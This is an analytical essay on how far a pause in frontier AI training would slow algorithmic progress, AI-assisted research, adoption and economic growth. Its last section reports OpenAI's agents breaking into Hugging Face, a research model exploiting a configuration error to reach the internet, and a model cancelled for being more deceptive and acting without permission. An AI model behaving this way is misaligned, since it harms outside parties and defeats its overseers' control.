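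Most of the gains were small. The activation function SwiGLU gave a 1.17x gain, a better way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44x, and a different learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05x. Four changes that separate a modern transformer from an early one gave 1.33x together, whereas multiplying their individual gains would give 3.55x.

Companies make much of their progress by accumulating changes of this kind. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find changes that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Ten gains of 1.2 times would make training about six times as efficient if they multiplied. If they overlapped as the gains in the small experiments did, a company would need many more to reach the same total.

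### Gains that grow with the size of the run

A scale-independent improvement saves the same proportion of compute whatever the size of the run, while the proportion saved by a scale-dependent improvement changes with size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the difference with two invented methods that both double efficiency at 10^15 FLOP. The table adds a middle row, on the assumption that the second method's gain rises by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

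| Compute of the run using the old method | Gain from a scale-independent method | Gain from a scale-dependent method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 2 | 2 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2 | 45 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2 | 1,000 |

These methods look the same in a test at 10^15 FLOP, but a second test at 10^17 would separate them, because the scale-dependent method would already give a gain of about 7. Real methods are harder to judge from small tests. Multi-query attention, a design that saves memory, looked unremarkable when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. Gains can also shrink as training runs get larger. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helped small runs but became useless or harmful with enough compute.

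### How much past progress depended on scale

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed successive GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models and sorted their improvements by whether they needed a lot of compute to be worthwhile. The team then tested several of the improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three methods that help at every model size gave a combined gain of about 3.5. Josephson puts the gain from the transformer at 10 to 50 in large models, and attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to date to improvements that depend on compute.

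The 99% is a rough judgement, because the team tested only one model size and relied on the literature to decide which methods depend on scale. One of the three methods behind the 3.5 was FlashAttention, which speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, so the 3.5 may partly measure time saved rather than FLOP saved.

Gundlach and colleagues measured scale dependence more directly. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another, at a range of sizes and fitted each with

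loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its advantage grows as C^0.28, which means that it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

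In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves gives a factor of 77 at the size of 2017's models and 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. A second scale-dependent change came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget, and all the scale-independent changes together cut it by a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three factors for 2023 gives about 3,400, close to the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues report for 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of their total comes from the two scale-dependent changes.

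The total is very uncertain because the researchers extended their curves from tiny models to runs tens of thousands of times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860. Most of the gain still depends on scale in both cases, but that conclusion rests mostly on one invention, the transformer. Even Josephson's longer list of scale-dependent advances consists almost entirely of the transformer and its derivatives.

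In the same experiments, the modern transformer and the early one had almost the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, so the routine improvements made since 2017 seem to help small and large models about equally. During a pause, researchers could find improvements like these in small runs and expect them to work in the largest runs allowed.

Mixture of experts, the design in Davidson's earlier example, may be an exception among newer methods. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant gain of 2, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20 at 10^20, with the gain still growing in both. The estimates differ, but both suggest that a constant factor of 2 is too low for large runs. Nobody has properly measured scale dependence for reinforcement learning.

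### What research would lose if runs stopped growing

If nobody had trained a model with more than about 10^18 FLOP, the transformer's efficiency gain would have stayed near 29-fold. The scale-independent changes would have brought the total to about 75-fold instead of 3,360-fold, roughly half as much on a logarithmic scale. Forethought starts from larger estimates of the total gain and reaches a similar conclusion. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and the transformer would still account for nearly all of the improvement.

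A pause now would hold runs at around 10^26 FLOP, where the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is already far larger. The sixfold yearly gain in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* should also include less of this scale effect than estimates that go back to 2012. Ho and colleagues measured the benefit of compute within families of transformers, so they did not count the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as new algorithmic progress.

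If past efficiency gains came partly from larger runs, a limit on run size would stay effective for longer than its supporters expect. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so they wanted to restrict research too. If runs cannot grow, the compute needed should fall more slowly, and the limit would depend less on restricting research.

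It is less clear whether researchers could still discover major new methods. Some methods may look useless, or even harmful, at every permitted scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that compute limits can therefore keep researchers from discovering methods as well as from using them. Davidson counters that researchers can extrapolate from small trials, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though very few projects run at frontier scale. Josephson partly agrees but replies that a "small" trial at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips.

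This reply improves the outlook for research under a limit on run size. A hundred H100s working for a month at 40% of their top speed perform about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of a 10^26 run. A company could run hundreds of trials this size without breaking the limit. The history of the transformer also supports Davidson's case. Its inventors trained their large version in three and a half days on eight chips, and its advantage was already obvious. Researchers found the field's most important scale-dependent method without a frontier-sized run, though they could not have known how much better it would become.

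### How much compute experiments use

Experiments together use far more compute than any single experiment does. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, failed runs, data generation and unreleased models.

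In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the methods could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on hardware equivalent to eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among the methods that used significant resources, the compute needed doubled each year.

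This result is compatible with the evidence for scale dependence, because Barnett counted methods without weighting them by their benefit. If one method in the other half contributed as much as twenty ordinary ones, losing that half would eliminate much more than half of the progress. The count also covers only methods that ended up in successful models, and leaves out the compute researchers used on failed ideas.

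### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

With fewer chips, researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, make each one smaller and spend more time analysing the results. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has put a number on this trade-off, in a model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

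If labour stays the same and experiment compute falls to a fifth, algorithmic progress slows to (1/5)^0.45, or 0.48, of its former pace. If efficiency had been growing sixfold a year, it would now grow about 2.4-fold a year.

The exponents are a modelling choice, and the formula assumes that labour can replace compute equally well however scarce compute becomes. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. The table shows how much slower progress would be with other elasticities, keeping the starting weights at 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour.

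| How easily labour replaces compute | Five times less compute | A hundred times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 1.8 times slower | 2.8 times slower |
| Greenblatt's formula (elasticity 1) | 2.1 times slower | 7.9 times slower |
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 2.8 times slower | 46 times slower |
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | 5 times slower | 100 times slower |

For a moderate cut in chips, "about twice as slow" is a reasonable estimate unless substitution is almost impossible. For a deep cut, the result depends almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution, and the data are not enough to determine its value. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using records of staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model, researchers and compute were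 substitutes. When they instead measured compute by how many near-frontier-size experiments it could support, the two were complements, meaning that neither was much use without the other.

The two results differ because frontier models kept growing. A company with ten times as many chips can run no more near-frontier experiments than before if each experiment has also become ten times as large. A limit on run size would stop this growth, so any additional chips would allow more experiments at the largest relevant size. A hardware restriction would not have this benefit.

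Greenblatt's formula also describes only the pace just after a cut. If researchers find the easy improvements first, they need more and more labour and compute to keep up the same pace, so holding both constant would gradually slow progress even without a cut. Companies' labour and compute did grow while efficiency was rising.

### Chips from a cancelled run

A ban on large runs could give researchers more compute. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and uses 200,000 for its largest run, 150,000 for experiments and 150,000 for customers. If it cancels the run and gives those chips to researchers, they would have 350,000 chips for experiments, 2.3 times as many as before. Under Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress would then be 1.46 times as fast.

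OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests a smaller effect over a whole year. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, cancelling them increases experiment compute by 11% and speeds up algorithmic progress by 5%. Cancelling a run that occupies 40% of a company's chips for three months frees, over the year, only a quarter of the compute assumed in the first example.

By the earlier central estimate, 54% of the normal growth in capability would continue with training compute frozen. Speeding up algorithmic progress by 5% would raise this to 57%, and speeding it up by 46% would raise it to 79%. Companies might not achieve the 46% speedup even with the chips available. They could use the chips to serve customers instead, or buy fewer new ones because they no longer needed them for a flagship model. Researchers would also need enough good ideas to test.

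### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Greenblatt's "labour" includes work by AI models, which now write code, run experiments and analyse results. The most detailed outside evidence on how much this helps comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models.

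Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to report extracts quoted by thezvi. The full report was about 100 pages long, but METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of the public version. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

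Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the AECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They now gain about 26 points a year (roughly 20 to 38), up from about 13.6.

Other analyses of the benchmarks widen the range. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions two more of METR's cautions, that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may have improved faster than other work, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

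METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the additional pace, AI assistance accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

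Much of the support for the 80% figure is not public, and the public evidence on productivity is hard to interpret. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. On Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour with the same experiment compute would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about twice what METR measured. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, since staff answered them quickly and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

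Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output if the code is as good and concise as before, but others at METR disagree. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour would speed up progress 1.5-fold, and a 1.9-fold speed-up from labour alone would require 3.2 times as much.

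More chips for experiments could explain part of the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from experiment compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Suppose labour and experiment compute each rose to 1.9 times what the old pace required. Progress would be 1.9 times as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 1.9^0.55, or 1.42, times as fast, which accounts for a little under half of the increase.

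Tadepalli's argument and METR's figure may conflict less than they seem to. If Anthropic added chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, it is reasonable to credit AI with the resulting progress. But whether the progress came through chips or AI assistants matters for a pause, because a restriction on hardware could remove the extra chips and leave the assistants. On Tadepalli's account, Anthropic would then lose more than half of its acceleration.

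### Why better assistants need new training runs

Training compute could still be important despite METR's finding, which is about why the pace of progress changed. A factor that contributes as much as before cannot explain a change in pace. Suppose that growing compute supplied 46% of the old trend, or about 6 of the 13.6 points a year, and still supplies 6 points a year today. That would be about a quarter of the current 26 points a year. Freezing the size of training runs would then remove as many points a year as it would have before, but a smaller share of progress.

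The acceleration also depended more directly on training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the recent gains in research came from unreleased models whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Staff using the newest one claimed twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The improved scores METR measured also came from newly trained models, not just from better methods that were already available.

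If a pause had begun in November, Anthropic could have kept all of these assistants, including the unreleased ones. Algorithmic research would not have fallen back to its 2024 pace unless the rules also barred companies from using their strongest models internally. Engineers could still have improved the assistants' scaffolds and given them more time to reason. The pause would have held back the next generation of assistants. If that generation doubled research labour again, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would speed up by another 46%, from 1.9 to 2.8 times the old rate. Under a pause, it would stay at 1.9 times.

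METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Its assessment was also of a company that was still training new models. Under a limit on run size, even excellent AI researchers could find methods that need more training compute than the rules allow.

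AI assistants also need chips, so during a pause a company would have to divide its supply between running more copies of them and running the experiments they propose. As assistants make research labour more plentiful, experiments are likely to become the scarcer input. A restriction on hardware would then slow research more than a limit on the size of single runs.

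## How much value remains in wider use of existing models

Most firms are far from using everything today's models can do, so they could gain more without new ones. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, argues that slower frontier progress would change little for businesses because most of them don't use the best models. That is a fair description of the typical firm, but the firms that spend most on AI move to new models quickly, and the cheap models that others use also improve through new training.

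### Why benefits arrive later than capabilities

Suppose an insurer's staff spend a fifth of their time on each claim writing letters. A model that wrote every letter instantly would save at most 20% of the time spent on a claim. If an employee still has to check each letter, which takes a third as long as writing it did, the saving falls to about 13%. To save more, the insurer has to connect the model to its claim files, decide which payments the model may approve alone, and retrain its staff. None of this requires a better model, although a more reliable one would need less checking.

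Many firms have barely begun to use existing models. In a US survey of small-business workers described in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 47% named privacy or security as a barrier, 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, and only about one in ten had been offered formal training. Only 6% of AI users mainly used it to automate work with little human involvement.

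The Census Bureau has the most representative figures on American firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, and 66% used it only to help workers with tasks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied, 2026) reports that the overall share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates from the same survey that the share reached about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees.

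Other counts are much higher. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that 55.9% of the corporate spending platform's business customers paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly, because Ramp counts payments by its own customers while the Census Bureau asks a representative sample about recent use. A payment also shows little about how much a firm uses AI. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1% of firms is $10,200.

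### What productivity studies have found

Experiments on single tasks often find large gains from using AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites one in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster than those without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve. An AI assistant improved performance at every education level, most of all among the less educated. But wider use doesn't always help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* also cites a study in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer than consultants without it.

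The gains look smaller across whole firms. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used data on more than 12,000 European and American firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4%. Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more innovative to begin with, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit. To avoid this, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. The benefit was larger where firms also invested in software, data or training. But the study counts big data analytics as AI and ends before coding agents became widespread, so the 4% is weak evidence of what 2026 models can add.

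Executives report even less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior managers at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results, 69% of the firms used AI but 89% saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. These are managers' impressions, but they are consistent with most firms having bought AI tools without reorganising much work around them.

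Some evidence suggests that newer AI helps the same workers more. In early 2025 METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In another experiment with newer tools, which began that August, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. The real benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR didn't test the effects of new models and new agent software separately, and the programmers had also gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement a training pause would have prevented.

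### Whether users need the newest models

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, support Mikhailov's claim. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) calculates that about 84% of the tokens from OpenRouter's top models came from models that scored more than 10% below the best available. In one week of August 2026, six models handled about 80% of this traffic. On average, they scored 77% as high as the best model and cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5. Large firms are economising as well. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45%, and that some businesses had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

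OpenRouter doesn't capture traffic that goes directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, where frontier models are likely to be more popular. Cheap models can also be new. By Tunguz's figures, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) averaged 47.5% of the frontier score in the three months from November 2025 and 70.9% in the three months to late May 2026, so users of cheap models were benefiting from a rapid succession of newly trained ones. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in June, the model accounted for 76% of its model family's tokens for the month in barely two weeks, according to Vercel (2026), which runs a gateway to AI models. A pause on only the largest runs might let this succession continue, but a ban on all new training would end it.

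Paying customers have also moved quickly to better models from their existing suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic users were using its Sonnet version, while the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 100 large companies by a16z, an investment firm that owns a stake in OpenAI. In that survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers were running Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, both released within the previous four months. Many OpenAI customers still used older models that worked well enough, but 46% had the recent GPT-5.2 in production.

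Usage of the most expensive model varies widely between samples. Tunguz cites Ramp data in which Fable 5 had 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11% of Anthropic spending a month after launch. But the *Model index* (2026) from Vantage, a cost-tracking company, shows that Fable 5 made up 28.4% of Vantage customers' spending on all models in the first part of August 2026. Opus 5, less than a month old, made up 31.6%, and the older Opus 4.8 had already fallen to 12.4%. Vantage's customers probably include more heavy technical users than Ramp's.

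Most firms can therefore differ from the firms that do most of the spending. Ramp estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, and that engineering teams do 72% of the spending it can assign to a department. Mikhailov's point holds for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but not for a software company whose agents fail at half the jobs it would like to give them.

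a16z describes such jobs as unsolved workloads. Developers try each new model on a task that no earlier model could do, and abandon it if it fails. Once a model succeeds, the developers have little reason to replace it. This would explain why *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions of the same models in use side by side, and why new releases still attract customers. During a pause, users would keep the tasks that AI already does well but would wait longer for the rest.

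Revenue also responds to new models. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in less than a quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's growth slowed in June, largely because the US government limited the rollout of Fable, but later recovered. Some of this revenue may have moved from one company to the other, so it is a poor measure of what the economy would lose if neither could release new models.

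### Falling prices also depend partly on training

Lower prices let more people use the same level of capability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running models on three benchmarks by multiplying the tokens they used by the prices of those tokens. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But running the newest frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger or reasoned for longer.

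Much of the price decline came from new models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship eleven weeks earlier. Luna cost a fifth as much per token and did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks. It did worse on the other 14, including a test of recall from long documents, where it scored 41.3% to GPT-5.5's 81.5%. Luna was therefore a cheaper substitute for some work but not all, and OpenAI had to train it before offering the lower price.

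Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly price reduction to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and distillation, and the rest of the decline to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. If every algorithmic gain needed a new model, a ban on weight changes would leave prices falling by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.3 a year instead of 5 to 10. The actual decline would be somewhat faster, because better inference software also works on existing models. Under a ban on larger base models only, companies could still train small, cheap models, and prices could keep falling at close to the usual pace.

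### Tasks that needed a new model

To show that a task needed a new model, researchers would have to give an older model equally good software and the same budget, and find that it still failed. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a major result in science, mathematics or medicine.

OpenAI's attempts at open problems in mathematics failed for a year, and a burst of successes came only with a stronger base model. In October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts, which Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts with a bank chatbot that still can't sort out a transfer. The timing of the successes is good evidence that the model mattered. But OpenAI may have improved its software and increased its computing budget at the same time, and it has not published a rerun with the older model.

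In medicine, many important advances come from specialised models rather than general ones. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It* (2026) gives the example of Google's AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene regulation. Biologists can't test all 9 billion possible mutations in a laboratory. Better software around a chatbot is unlikely to replace a model trained on biological data. Townhall also mentions Queen of Hearts, a model that reads heart traces and recognises heart attacks that the usual criteria miss.

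Townhall uses such cases to argue that an AI slowdown could harm patients, but these models don't need training runs as large as those for frontier language models. A limit on very large runs would probably not affect them, while a ban on all training would need an exemption for them. The argument that a frontier pause would cause harm is stronger where researchers rely on general models, as in the antibiotics work OpenAI described in September 2026.

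### Chips for users instead of training

A pause could help existing users by easing the shortage of chips for inference. In spring 2026 Anthropic had frequent outages, and its attempts to save computing capacity accidentally made Claude Code perform worse at least three times, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). In July the company still limited subscribers' use of Fable 5, which Willison (2026) attributes to scarce compute. In the earlier example of a company with 500,000 chips, moving 200,000 from a cancelled run to inference would increase the number serving customers from 150,000 to 350,000.

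More than doubling capacity wouldn't more than double the benefit, because the extra chips would go to less urgent uses and firms without suitable workflows would still have little use for them. Falling prices suggest that supply had also become less tight by autumn. Ramp's average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, and by another 21% over the month before its November report. Part of the drop came from customers switching to cheaper models, so top models may still have been scarce. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth, given more data centres. But companies might not keep building them during a pause, since future models are one of the main reasons they invest.

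### Estimates of the economic cost

Guthmann had seen no great analysis of how much benefit would be lost in a pause. The most explicit model comes from Bayesian Investor (2026), an investment blog, which published it in May. It assumes that an international pause from 2028 to 2030 makes capabilities improve five times more slowly and cuts spending on training by 90%, though cheaper compute encourages inference, which partly offsets the loss. In this scenario, AI revenue in 2028 is $911 billion instead of $1.52 trillion, and the S&P 500 share index immediately falls by 27.8%.

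The share-price figure is a poor measure of the loss from the pause itself. In the model, regulation keeps AI progress at half its unrestricted rate after the pause ends, and AI revenue without a pause would reach $200 trillion by 2040. Lost revenue during the two years of the pause is about $1.8 trillion, less than 1% of the undiscounted total through 2040. This is why a four-year pause lowers share prices by 29.6%, only slightly more than the 27.5% for a one-year pause. The model also uses a guess of 50% for the share of AI's near-term value that depends on new frontier training, and the blog describes some of its assumptions as fairly arbitrary.

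A simpler calculation shows how much the result depends on the assumed growth. In the table, a one-year pause is assumed to remove half of AI's contribution to growth that year in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one. The first two rows use forecasts by Acemoglu and by Filippucci and colleagues, which Aldasoro and colleagues cite. The third uses a scenario from The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), in which AI doubles productivity in a fifth of the economy, and spreads the gain over ten years. The fourth uses Amodei's prediction, quoted in the same article, that American growth will rise from 2% to 10–15% a year. The last uses the 30% growth that *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes for AI able to transform the whole economy.

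| Assumption about AI | Addition to yearly growth (percentage points) | Output lost after a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | $10 billion |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.2 to 0.6 | $30 billion to $90 billion |
| Doubled productivity in a fifth of the economy | 1.8 | $270 billion |
| Amodei | 8 to 13 | $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion |
| 30% growth | 28 | $4.2 trillion |

The highest figure is 400 times the lowest, and the true uncertainty is larger because a pause would not remove half the growth in every row. The modest forecasts mostly describe wider use of abilities that AI already has, so a training pause would remove little of that growth. Growth of 30% would require systems that don't yet exist, and a pause could remove nearly all of it. A sound single estimate would require knowing how much of AI's yearly benefit depends on models that developers have yet to train,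 and how quickly firms would adopt them.

### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

The table's last column shows the loss in one year's output. If growth returns to its old rate but output doesn't catch up, the economy loses roughly that much every year afterwards. If output does catch up, the yearly loss ends, but people don't get back what they missed in the meantime. Suppose a new model would save a hospital $1 million a year starting in 2027, and a pause delays it until 2028. From then on the hospital saves as much as it would have without the pause, but it never recovers the $1 million it would have saved in 2027. Knowledge is easier to recover, because a theorem is still true if it is proved a year later.

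Later progress can't undo deaths, so the harm from delaying a life-saving advance depends on how long the delay lasts. If a new drug would save 50,000 lives a year and a pause delays it by six months, 25,000 more people die. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* says American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so this delay would cost around $250 billion. The same valuation would apply to any deaths from AI that a pause prevented.

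It is hard to estimate how much a six-month pause would delay new drugs. Drug development takes about 10 to 15 years, and much of that time goes to trials in people. Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?* cites a Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 drug candidates developed with AI, about 10% of which succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 6%. Existing models can keep producing such candidates during a pause. A discovery that needs the next model would come later, but the drug might be delayed by less than the full pause if it would have had to wait for laboratory space or trial patients anyway.

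Wider use of existing AI tools could save lives and money during a pause in frontier training. Townhall argues against slowing medical AI, citing an estimate that broader use of AI could save American health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year. Hospitals could pursue those savings during the pause as long as they could keep buying and using the tools.

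## What happened when companies paused or had less compute

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training for safety reasons, and Chinese companies have spent years building models with far fewer chips than their American rivals. These cases provide only a rough check on the estimates based on growth rates, because we can't observe how the same companies would have progressed without the pauses or with more chips.

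### OpenAI's two stops

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI first halted all jobs in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one. It also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and product work also continued.

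OpenAI gave no start or end date for the two-week pause, which fell sometime between the July attack and the August statement. Press accounts tend to present the pause as a reaction to the attack, but OpenAI also cited early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be capable of critical cyberattacks. It reached that conclusion on 7 August.

*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after the statement, and said that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. This does not show that the pause had no effect on progress. Astra was already good enough at hacking on 7 August to worry its developers, so much of its training must have been finished by then. OpenAI has also never published the release date it originally planned, so nobody can say whether Astra came out on time or several weeks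 late.

Any larger loss of progress would come from delaying the big RL run, because its results would have reached users after September. OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October after a second stop. Press reports on the restart don't mention the big run, but if it restarted then too, its delay lasted more than six weeks, at least three times as long as the pause in the headlines.

The second stop began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, so either OpenAI waited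 18 days before it stopped or the date is wrong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems during the pause, and that they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

During this pause, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates to 28 September. The model had become more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the paused models, and that it hoped to use the same base model for further RL. OpenAI therefore lost a release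 and some RL, but kept the pretraining.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The cancelled release makes the pause's effect harder for outsiders to estimate, because a gap in OpenAI's releases that autumn could be due to the pause, the cancellation or both.

Even complete data might not show whether the pauses slowed progress, because they were so short. At Anthropic's recent pace of 26 AECI points a year, a company that made no progress for two weeks would lose one point, which is within the margin of error for a single model. We should therefore expect no visible damage even if the pause delayed OpenAI by the full two weeks.

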